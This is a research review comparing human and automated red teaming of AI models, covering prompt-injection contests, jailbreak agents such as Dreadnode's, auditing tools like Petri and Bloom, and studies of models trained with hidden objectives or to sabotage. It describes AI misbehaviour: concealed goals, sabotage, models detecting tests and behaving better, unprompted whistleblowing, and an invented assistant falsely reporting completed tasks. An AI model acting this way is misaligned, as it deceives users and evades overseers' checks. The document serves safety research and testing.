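| | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Wallace and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Get harmful answers | Hide instructions from an agent's user | Hide instructions from an agent's user |
| People | Up to three experts per request, 30 minutes each | Hundreds of contestants, pooled | Contestants, apparently from late 2025 |
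| Program | Six ready-made attacks, one message each | One search with up to 800 queries | A trained attacker that can practise on the target |
| Result for people | 19.6 to 65.4 points ahead | 100% | 13% |
| Result for the program | Behind on all three defences | 69% | 84% |

Better attackers are certainly part of the explanation. As late as November 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers tended to either repeat known strategies or produce "novel but ineffective attacks". Li and colleagues' study used attacks from that generation. A year later, a general-purpose model with a good search procedure could match a strong contestant, at least on the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested. GPT-Red starts from a more capable model and adds training on the task. The scenarios and the target stayed the same across GPT-5.5 without access, GPT-5.5 with access, and GPT-Red, so the gains from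 each to the next are hard to explain by anything other than improvements in the attacker.

The type of task also changed in a way that favours programs. Software can usually judge whether a prompt injection worked, so a program can improve its attacks over thousands of attempts with little risk of learning to fool the judge. Harmful conversations are harder to score. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, it needed a detailed marking scheme and extra filters to reject attempts that scored highly without getting any new harmful information from the target.

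GPT-Red's result doesn't overturn what Li and colleagues found about conversations, because it comes from a task with a single hidden message, and the contest that supplied the scenarios didn't let people adapt over several turns either. Programs have also improved at conversation, but there is no human result to compare with the 76% success rate of the conversation-planning program in Liu and colleagues' tests. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test a current multi-turn attack program and a group of experts on the same requests, with the same limit on turns.

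The remaining differences are in how researchers counted success. Li and colleagues gave people several chances at each request. Nasr and colleagues credited people with the best result from hundreds of participants. OpenAI's 13% is probably an average that includes failed and poorly aimed attacks. Switching from the best of many people to the average attack could make people look far worse, even if neither people nor programs had changed. In Nasr and colleagues' data, people's success rate ranges from 100% for the whole crowd to a fraction of 1% for single attempts on the hardest models.

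Some of the reversal is therefore real and some of it comes from the scoring, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. The best programs of 2026 probably beat most individual testers at prompt injection when the goal is fixed and the attacker can query the target freely. The search from 2025 had already beaten two of the three people who completed its scenarios, and GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker. It is less certain that GPT-Red would beat a large crowd concentrating on one model.

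It may also matter who ran each study. People won most clearly in the study by Scale, which sells human red teaming, and the program won most clearly in the study by OpenAI, which built GPT-Red. Both companies were open about their methods and the limits of the comparison. But each had more reason to get the best out of one side, and Scale's use of default settings and OpenAI's use of borrowed human attacks are consistent with that.

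### Looking for a fault that researchers planted

A contest can show how often people and programs reach a known goal, but nobody knows how many other faults the target has. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a known fault into a model and asking others to find it without telling them what it is. This is closer to discovering a new issue than any of the comparisons above.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in AI training would reward, even when this made its answers worse for users. The model didn't admit to this goal. Four teams of researchers then investigated it without knowing the goal, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

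In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent that could question the model and use some tools for looking inside it. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

Four teams are too few to say with confidence that three out of four is better than 42%. Their result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to over 99%. The teams and the agent had the same goal and the same model but different tools, and a team of specialists could also divide up the work, discuss what they found and decide to change direction. The team that could only talk to the model failed, which suggests that access may matter as much as whether the investigator is a person, so one missing tool could account for a large difference between people and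 a program.

The rise from 13% to 42% also resembles what happened in the contests. A single automated run performed poorly, as a single contestant often did, and pooling results made both look much stronger. Anyone comparing the agent with a team of researchers should therefore decide beforehand whether to use one run or many.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of problems, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. The set was designed to show which tools help an automated investigator, and some tools that did well in isolation were of little use to the agent. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so success on these models won't translate directly to a commercial product. But the models would suit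 a comparison of people and programs well. Human teams could investigate a random sample of them with the same tools and number of hours as the agent, and researchers could count how many faults each side found and how many only one side found.

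## How are people and automation combined?

Developers who use both people and programs have to decide who does which part of the work. There are five main arrangements, and each tends to fail in its own way:

| Arrangement | What people do | What the program does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set the goals | Write goals or scenarios | Runs many versions of each | Vague goals lead to unrealistic tests, and other risks go untested |
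| The program suggests | Choose and edit probes | Proposes probes | People stay within the range of the suggestions |
| A finding becomes a test | Find and describe a fault | Builds a test that it can repeat | The test goes out of date |
| People check the results | Confirm and rank failures | Runs probes in bulk and flags candidates | Failures with low scores go unread |
| Separate work | Test on their own | Tests on its own | Duplicate findings, and neither side builds on the other's |

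One system can use several of these at different stages.

### People set the goals and a program runs them

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team came to combine human testers with automation. The team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Doing everything by hand had become impractical, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit. A tester chooses a goal, and PyRIT can then vary a starting prompt, convert it into other formats, run attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and score the results. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, counts more than 70 converters but notes that users must assemble PyRIT's building blocks themselves.

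People still decide what to test. Microsoft's testers start from the harm a particular product could cause and work backwards to ways of causing it. They also design attacks that combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one operation, they used such an attack to extract private user data, and wrote all the prompt injections by hand.

Sometimes people use a program only to repeat prompts they have written. To test an image generator for gender bias, one team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. The program sent each prompt 50 times so that the team could look for a pattern, since one picture of a male boss is little evidence of bias. The team labelled the pictures themselves.

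Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped their team find serious faults faster and cover more risks. They don't give figures for testing with and without it, so this is the team's impression of its own tool. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in PyRIT, which it has built into its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025).

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives the program more freedom. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", usually a short description of a scenario. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor, a language model, plays a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, to see whether the target model will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the user's details, writes the target's background instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an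 earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation on up to 38 scales, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and researchers read the most worrying conversations.

The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Some models tried to report the fictional companies they worked for, even when a company was doing something harmless like putting sugar in sweets. Researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time and found that the models reported less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved. The program produced many cases of this odd behaviour, but people decided it was worth explaining and designed the follow-up.

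When instructions are vague, the auditor model has to fill in the details, often implausibly. The target may then detect the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. Researchers rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail, and a second model checked the auditor's messages for realism before the target saw them. On Claude models, signs that the target had detected the test fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the realism check alone, and 47.3% with both.

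In the more realistic tests, however, some targets took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, they seem to have missed the opportunity to misbehave because the researchers had made it less obvious. A lower failure rate can therefore mean a worse test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) raises the related problem that an auditor's results can depend on the context it receives.

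Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026. An add-on, Dish, lets researchers test the target with its real background instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted outsiders to see the results as neutral. This was reasonable, because it had been using Petri to compare its own models with its competitors', and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked as the least risky in the first release.

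### Dreadnode's 674 attacks in three hours

Dreadnode's system automates work that PyRIT leaves to its users. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, writes the code, runs it and reports the findings. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform, and Dheekonda previously worked on PyRIT at Microsoft.

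In a demonstration, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours. The operator described the objectives and reviewed the results, but wrote no code. Operators can also redirect the agent during a run and correct its judge's verdicts afterwards.

The paper gives an attack success rate of 85%, but its own table of outcomes doesn't support that figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
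|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Full and partial successes total only 421, so the other 152 findings must be refusals. The system also rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. Even the 59.5% comes from an automated judge, which was the same model that helped write the attacks.

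The number of attacks is also a poor measure of how many distinct failures the agent found. The attacks covered 68 goals, with about ten attacks per goal, so there can be at most 68 different examples in OpenAI's sense. The goals came from Dreadnode's own collection, and the agent was not asked to look for issues outside it.

Dheekonda and colleagues say that the system reduces weeks of work to hours. They measured the three hours the work took with the system, but did not measure how long it takes without it. They acknowledge that comparing the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's would require a controlled experiment.

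### A program suggests probes and people choose

A program can also write the first draft of the tests. In Bloom, another tool that began at Anthropic, a researcher describes a behaviour and a language model writes scenarios that might bring it out. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, lets users edit the scenarios before running them. Research systems such as HAAC and PersonaTeaming also suggest tests for people to use or change.

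*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers first generate a small sample and check whether it captures the intended behaviour. It describes this step as the most hands-on part of the process. If the sample is wrong, the researcher can change the description of the behaviour before paying for hundreds of conversations.

People who work from a program's list of ideas may consider only the ideas on it. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias, and the questions differed greatly between models. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A researcher could edit every question on GPT-5's list and still not notice that loaded questions were missing. Writing down a few ideas before looking at the program's list would make such gaps easier to see, but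 it would save less time.

### A human finding becomes a repeatable test

A fault that a person finds may return in the next version of the model, so developers want a test they can rerun without that person. OpenAI created such a test after GPT-4o imitated a tester's voice, and Microsoft's red team helps build new tests for the kinds of harm it discovers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), guidance from a software security nonprofit, emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

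Bloom can build such a test from a description of the fault and some example conversations. Models work out what the examples have in common, write new scenarios, act them out with the target and score the results. Gupta and colleagues tried this with a fault Anthropic already knew about, a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options. Bloom generated sets of 50 tests from four example conversations, and these sets ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's original evaluation.

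They also checked the judge against people's scores on 40 conversations. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order. This is encouraging, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at that model's earlier mistakes, so agreement might be lower with another judge or another kind of fault.

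A large test set may contain few distinct scenarios. Bloom has a setting for variety, and at 0.2 a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four variations on each. The results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. On a ten-point scale, models with and without one planted personality trait differed by only about one point when GPT-5 was the tester, but by about six with other testers. A developer using a weak tester could conclude that a fault had gone when the test had merely failed to provoke it.

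Repeatable tests also become less useful as developers train against them. This happened with the attacks that Google replayed on Gemini 2.5. An old test can show that a known fault has returned, but passing it is weak evidence that similar faults are gone.

### A program finds candidates and people check them

When Microsoft (2024) launched PyRIT, it said automation could do routine tasks and point people to risky areas that need more attention. The second use leaves people to confirm and rank what the program finds. This checking can take a lot of time, but one experiment measured what it can add.

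In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five, using about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

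The program's average scores and written report exposed only one of the three. Bowman correctly identified all five models by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations. One of the most useful scores was for "bizarre" behaviour, which isn't an obvious place to look for sabotage.

The program's summaries of individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when it combined the summaries. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is about 2.08, hardly different from a harmless model's. A person who opens the 20 highest-scoring conversations sees the problem immediately.

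This is good evidence that a person improved this particular audit, but the test involved only three saboteurs, none trained to hide, and one unusually experienced auditor. All five models also behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that the program would have caught all three saboteurs unaided if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program might also have exposed more of the saboteurs without Bowman's help if its report had listed the worst conversations instead of relying on averages.

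People who read only the highest-scoring results also depend on the program's scores. They can correct false alarms, but they won't see a failure that the judge scores as harmless. In fields where Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges less reliable, such as medicine and cybersecurity, experts would also need to read some low-scoring replies.

### People and programs work separately

A team can also have people and programs test the same product independently, then combine the findings. Published examples are hard to find. Microsoft does something similar, with a red team that tests particular products while partner teams run standard safety tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the red team's discoveries can inform new standard tests, but they don't describe combining the two sets of findings.

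When testers and the program work separately, the program's suggestions can't narrow the testers' ideas, but effort is wasted. The program can't expand on a tester's discovery until the end, and both may spend days on the same fault. Someone then has to identify duplicate findings, which is difficult when the testers provide a written explanation and the program produces thousands of scored replies.

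The overlap between the failures found by people and those found by a program can help developers estimate how many both missed. Suppose people find 20 distinct failures and a program finds 30, with 10 in common, for a total of 40. The program found half of the failures that people found. If it also found about half of all failures, there are about 60 in total, and about 20 have not been found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up in the next.

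The estimate assumes that the program is equally likely to find a failure whether or not people found it. In practice, some failures are probably easy for both to find and others hard for both, which would make the overlap large and the estimate of 60 too low. If people and programs tend to find different kinds of failure, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The calculation is still more informative than a pooled total, but developers can use it only if neither side has access to the other's findings during the test.

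### How one observation becomes a large test set

In an invented example, a public library has an AI assistant that can renew loans and book rooms. A tester asks about a book and then, before the assistant has done anything, writes "Great, so that's renewed." The assistant agrees and gives a new return date, but the loan record hasn't changed.

To find out how far the problem extends, the tester first writes a one-paragraph instruction telling an auditor model to play a library member who is in a hurry and talks as if each request has already gone through. The program combines six library services, five kinds of member and four ways of speaking into 120 scenarios, and runs each one five times, for a total of 600 conversations.

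A judge model flags 80 of them, and a librarian reads those 80. Twenty are false alarms, because the assistant only promised to pass the request to staff. The other 60 are real failures of two kinds. In 48, the assistant never tried to do what the member asked. In 12, it tried, received an error message and reported success anyway. The tester had never seen this second fault, and it probably needs a different repair. The librarian also ranks the failures, putting false room bookings first because a group could arrive and find no room, while a false renewal usually leads to a small fine.

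The developers then build a test to run on every new version. They choose 30 scenarios that cover both faults, and add 30 in which the assistant does complete the request. Without the second 30, an assistant could pass by always denying that it had done anything. Software compares each reply with the library's records, so nobody has to read the results. The developers run each scenario ten times, so each new version requires another 600 conversations.

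One remark has led to the discovery of two distinct failures and to a test set of 60 scenarios. But all the conversations concern false claims about completed requests. If the assistant also reveals what other members have borrowed, these conversations probably won't show it, and someone will have to notice that problem separately.

### What practitioners need from automation

People who do this work want tools they can adapt to their own field. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts must supply the first examples and principles in a new field, because the program has nothing to learn from until they do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes most existing tools as research code that often lacks regular maintenance and wasn't designed for large commercial systems.

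Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that developers should judge automation by what it does for testers as well as by its speed. Their evidence comes mainly from earlier research with content moderators, who remove harmful posts from websites, so it is an argument by analogy and not a survey of red teamers. They make three demands:

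- **Proficiency.** Tools should help testers to become more skilled. New testers could train on material that gets gradually more disturbing, and a program could produce variations on prompts that experts have written.
- **Agency.** Testers should keep control of the important decisions. Software could make distressing images look like drawings, for example, so that people can still judge them with less exposure.
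- **Adaptability.** Tools should allow for local circumstances. Automated moderation has removed pictures of breastfeeding that broke no rules, and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

Automation can also add to people's work. Some content moderators had to review many harmless posts that software had wrongly flagged, which left less time for the harmful ones. The same could easily happen to testers who check a program's results.

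The analogy with content moderation is weaker when it comes to skill. Moderators have to deal with whatever users post, while red teamers can often choose what to look for. A tool that saves them from writing code may leave more time for that choice, as Dheekonda and colleagues argue for Dreadnode's agent. Zhang and colleagues' concern about agency still applies, because an operator who only types goals and reads reports may learn little about why an attack worked. Dreadnode lets operators inspect the agent's code and every conversation, but they would need the time and incentive to do so. Zhang and colleagues propose designs but report no experiment, so they don't establish whether tools built around testers' skills would find more failures than tools built for speed.

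## Do people find more when a program suggests tests?

In most experiments, people find more failures in a given time when a program suggests what to try. The gains in controlled studies from 2022 to 2026 range from about 1.5 to 10 times as many failures. But the largest gains come from old, narrow models, and it is much less clear whether suggestions help a whole group of testers find faults it would otherwise have missed.

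### A class of 71 students

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration), a system in which AI helpers assist a person at several stages of a test. The testers were 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never done red teaming. The target was a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5, with instructions to be helpful and put customer satisfaction first. Each student tested it for 12 minutes with the AI helpers and 12 minutes without them. Thirty-five students started without the helpers and 36 with them, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

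In the assisted round, a student first chose a product and the kinds of failure to look for, such as unsafe advice or invented facts. One helper then proposed three probes, each with a named tactic and a reason for trying it. For unsafe advice, it might suggest a message from a shopper who wants a supplement to control her mother's blood sugar because her mother can't afford her medication. The student could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. A second helper, the Detector, read the finished conversation and flagged any failures, giving each a type and a level of risk. A third drafted a short report. In the unaided round, students used the same interface but did all of this themselves.

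| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average of the students' own success rates | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |

The students sent 25% more probes with help, but that explains little of the increase in successes. At the unaided success rate, 310 probes would have produced about 14.

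Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no success in either round. The six declines are weak evidence that help did harm, because four of those students had one success without help and none with it. The 35 are more concerning, because they were about half the class and found nothing in 12 minutes even with a program supplying ideas.

### Who decided that an attack had worked?

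Officially, the students judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. An attack counted as a success if the student's notes and final report described it as one. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to extract the student's verdict from these documents, not to judge the shopping assistant's reply.

Students wrote those reports themselves when they worked without help, but a program usually wrote them when they had help. The program based its drafts partly on the Detector's verdict, and students submitted 150 of its 160 drafts unedited. The program and the Detector ran on the same Google model. So when an unedited draft reported a failure, the same model had produced both the verdict that the assistant failed and the report of it, which GPT-5.2 then recorded as the student's opinion.

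The students can't have accepted everything the Detector flagged, because it flagged 275 of the 310 assisted probes and only 51 counted as successes. But this is hard to reconcile with the labels they entered. The students gave the same failure type as the Detector on 264 of the 275 flagged probes. They also rated 133 of all 310 probes as high or critical in severity, so at least 82 had a serious rating without counting as successes. Perhaps some students used the labels to record the failure a probe was meant to trigger. Park and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

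The judging could produce much of the result by itself. Suppose the assistant gave a faulty reply to 10% of probes in both rounds. If students working alone noticed 40% of these faults, they would report a success rate of 4%. If the Detector helped them notice every fault but also persuaded them to accept false alarms on 7% of the sound replies, they would report about 16%, even though their attacks were no better. Only the part of the increase that came from noticing more faults would be a real benefit.

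Results for the probes that students wrote themselves give some idea of what was going on:

| Who wrote the probe | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program, in the assisted round | 34 of 178 | 19.1% |
| The student, in the assisted round | 17 of 132 | 12.9% |
| The student, in the unaided round | 11 of 248 | 4.4% |

The difference between 19.1% and 12.9% isn't statistically significant. If the program's probes and the students' own were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The gap between 12.9% and 4.4% is much less likely to be chance, and the program wrote neither of those sets of probes. The 310 assisted probes produced 51 successes. They would have produced 40 if all of them had succeeded at the 12.9% rate, and 14 at the unaided rate. By this rough estimate, about 70% of the gain (26 of the 37 extra successes) didn't depend on the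 program's wording.

Students may have learned from the suggestions and then written better probes. One said the program had helped them to think systematically about tactics "instead of randomly guessing prompts". But the Detector may also have led students to count more replies as failures, and those who kept writing their own probes may have been better attackers to begin with. The success rate of the 21 students who sent no suggested probes would help to isolate the effect of the Detector and the draft reports, but Park and colleagues don't give it.

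To address this, the paper recommends having experts judge the conversations without knowing which round each came from. There are only 558 probes, with replies of three to five sentences, so one person could probably do this in a few days. Until someone does, the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% is good evidence that students reported more failures with help, but weaker evidence that they caused more.

### Each person searched more widely, but the group did not

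With help, the average student tried 3.3 tactics instead of 2.5, and 3.1 kinds of product instead of 2.5. The number of failure types students looked for barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6. Some of the increase in tactics and products probably comes from students sending more probes, since the number of probes grew by roughly as much.

The unaided group as a whole tried every tactic and found every type of failure on the researchers' list, so help led more people to try known tactics without adding new ones. This still has some value, because a developer learns very little if only two beginners try a tactic and fail. Without help, only two of the 71 students tried to extract private information, and only two claimed a professional qualification to get around a restriction. With help, at least four students tried each tactic, and the number who tried a typical one rose from 10 to about 21.

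However, the experiment could hardly have detected a new tactic from the group. The researchers classified the probes using the same list that the program drew its suggestions from, so they would have put an original idea under "Other" or in the nearest category. Park and colleagues also did not count distinct failures, so the 51 successes could be 51 different faults or a few faults that many students found.

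Suggestions can help each tester find more faults while the group as a whole finds fewer. Suppose ten testers working alone find two faults each, with no overlap, for a total of 20. With suggestions, each finds five, but all of them come from the same eight, so the developer learns about eight faults instead of 20.

A recent experiment in ordinary software security did count distinct findings, and it had a better result. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of people doing penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. One member of each pair could use a language model. Those with a model found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses each, against 4.1 for those without, and did better in 18 of the pairs. Together, the people with a model found 104 distinct weaknesses of all kinds, against 62 for the people without.

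So the group gained 68%, while the average individual's count of serious findings more than doubled. We'd expect this gap if people using a model often found the same things. The model also increased minor findings by a larger percentage than serious ones. Some serious weaknesses turned up only in the group without a model, so a developer who gave every tester one might have missed them. The target was conventional software, though, and testers' findings may overlap more or less when the target is an AI model.

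### Copying the suggestions and accepting the verdicts

Thirty-three students sent only probes that HAAC suggested, 21 sent only their own, and 17 mixed the two. In a survey afterwards, 24 said the program had helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while 10 thought their own attacks were more creative or effective. One student found the suggestions very useful as a starting point but much less useful once they had a clear idea of their own.

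Six of the 71 students described anchoring, in which an example seen early shapes later ideas. One noticed that they had started to write in the program's style. Another wondered whether the examples "might have constrained my thought process". More students may have been affected, because people don't always notice what has influenced them. A better measure would be whether the students' own probes resembled one another more after they had seen suggestions. Park and colleagues leave open whether repeated use would make testers more alike.

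Over-reliance, in which people accept a program's output without checking it properly, is easier to see in the data. Students agreed with the Detector on 264 of the 275 probes it flagged (96%), and their severity ratings matched its ratings on 81%. Agreement alone does not prove over-reliance, since people should agree with a program when it is right, but the Detector flagged 89% of everything it read. One student complained that it "wanted to over report", and another said that it flagged safe conversations for trivial reasons. Others were grateful that it caught failures they would have missed. Students rated 43% of probes as high or critical in severity with help and 14% without.

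The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, which gives developers more detail, but less of it comes from the person who did the test. The clearest sign of this is that 150 reports went in unedited. One student said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". OpenAI asks its outside experts to give their reasons, and a program's reasons are a poor substitute because the company could have generated them without hiring anyone.

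Park and colleagues distinguish between suggesting a probe and giving a finished verdict. Testers who get a suggested probe still have to choose it, send it and decide what to do next, whereas those who get a verdict only have to accept or reject it, and accepting is quicker. If that is right, developers should focus more on which step the help replaces than on how much help testers get.

### Larger gains on older models

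The best controlled comparison, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), predates widespread use of chatbots. The paper introduced AdaTest, in which a person and a language model write tests in rounds. The tester starts with a few sentences on one topic, and GPT-3 writes dozens more like them. The program runs these on the model being tested and lists those closest to failing first. The tester reads the top few and keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 imitates in the next round.

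This can gradually lead to a failure that neither the tester nor the program started with. One tester looked for complaints that a commercial sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative, would label positive. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier gave a 94% chance.

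Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and language technology. Each had eight minutes per task to find failures in either the classifier or GPT-2, an early language model used here to complete sentences. They used AdaTest for half the tasks and CheckList, an earlier tool that fills in sentence templates, for the rest. The order of the tools was random. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. Across 80 combinations of person and task, AdaTest did worse only once, by a single test.

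CheckList was also a fairly strong baseline. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), testers who received its short descriptions of what to test found much more severe problems than those who worked unaided. People wrote those descriptions, so useful suggestions don't have to come from a program.

A second group of 24 people, who had no technical background, looked for acceptable political comments that a content moderation model would label as toxic. They worked by hand for five minutes, then with AdaTest for ten, and found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Some of the improvement must come from practice, because the unaided session always came first. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold improvement, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

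In the same experiment, testers wrote less convincing comments for the political side they didn't belong to, and suggestions didn't fix this. Half of the testers were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote comments for both sides. Other participants then judged whether they could imagine posting the comments written for their own side, and they accepted twice as many when the tester shared their politics. A tool that produces tests ten times faster will also produce unconvincing ones faster if the person choosing them doesn't know the group concerned.

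### Smaller gains on a harder target

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave people more limited help. Paid contractors tried to write injuries that would get past a classifier meant to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and offered replacements, ranked by how much they would lower it. The contractors still had to think of the scene and make sure that someone in it got hurt.

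| Target | Time per success without the tool | Time per success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier retrained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time by 35% on the original classifier and by 41% on the retrained one, even though the retraining had included attacks made with the same tool. The estimate of 44 minutes for unassisted work on the retrained classifier is rough, but its confidence interval (31 to 67) doesn't overlap with the one for assisted work (24 to 29). The contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tool.

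Expressed as successes in the same amount of time, the gains compare as follows:

| Experiment | Testers | What the program supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and Lundberg | 10 experts | Whole tests | about 5 times |
| Ribeiro and Lundberg | 24 non-experts | Whole tests | about 10 times, or 4 after allowing for practice |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors | Replacement words | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
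| Park and colleagues | 71 students | Probes, verdicts and reports | 4.6 times |

The gains probably depend on how easily the target fails. Ribeiro and Lundberg's classifier didn't recognise "I really like this place" as positive, so a program that tried many ordinary sentences would soon find mistakes. There are far fewer mistakes to find in a system where a single success takes 44 minutes. The experiments also differ in how much help the program gave, so the table can't separate the two explanations. None of them tested the program without a person, so the gains are all relative to people working alone.

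### Giving the tester more control

AdaTest's users could steer it only by choosing which tests to keep. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced AdaTest++, a version that also lets users ask for tests in plain language. They first watched six researchers who specialise in the harms of algorithms, then turned the researchers' strategies into request templates that less experienced people could fill in.

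Six staff at a technology company, including engineers and project managers, then used it for 30 minutes each. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias against particular groups, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures a minute on average. Earlier studies had reported 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList, but on simpler tasks with a topic already chosen. The study had no comparison condition, so it can't establish whether the new features helped.

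In the study, the language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot, often because a person had pointed it in a promising direction. One participant, who knew that language models can be biased about gender, asked it for sentences in the style of news reports about female priests, and two of the sentences it wrote made the classifier fail.

At first, the participants drew their ideas mostly from their own lives. One wrote arithmetic questions because a children's maths textbook was nearby. Later, they got more ideas from unexpected answers to the program's tests. Only two of the 27 topics they created overlapped, whereas anchoring might lead us to expect more similar topics. Six people working on two different tasks is too small a group to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a program's suggestions needn't make testers' ideas alike if the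 testers decide what to ask for.

Giving testers control also led to confirmation bias. A tester who suspected prejudice against Mormons asked for sentences that showed it, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons. Two testers who thought the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. A program that writes whatever people request can quickly produce a lot of one-sided evidence for a mistaken theory. As a simple safeguard, the program could add a few tests that the target should pass if the theory is right.

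### Professionals and their fictional characters

PersonaTeaming is a more recent attempt to combine human ideas with automated rewriting, and the evidence for its two halves is very different. The automated half adds personas, short descriptions of fictional people, to RainbowPlus, the generator that keeps a large archive of varied attacks. A political strategist and a yoga instructor would make the same request in different ways, so the program rewrites each prompt as a given persona might. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best persona raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 11% to 28%, which is the basis for its headline gain of "up to 144.1%".

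The gain was smaller when Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tried the method on six models:

| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Average success rate | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| The most successful fixed expert | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Experts invented by the program | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary users invented by the program | 16.0% | 0.67 |
| Two fixed ordinary users | 14.3% and 13.3% | 0.57 and 0.63 |

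The best persona improved the success rate by 68%. The expert personas that the program invented are more useful in practice, because they raised both success and diversity without anyone having to know in advance which persona would work. But these figures don't show that personas exposed more kinds of failure, because GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the replies, and the diversity score is again based on shared words.

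Deng and colleagues built an interface in which human testers write their own personas, edit the resulting prompts and ask for further suggestions. Eleven people who evaluate or red team AI systems for a living tried it. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes choosing from a menu of risks and attack styles, and 30 minutes with the persona tool.

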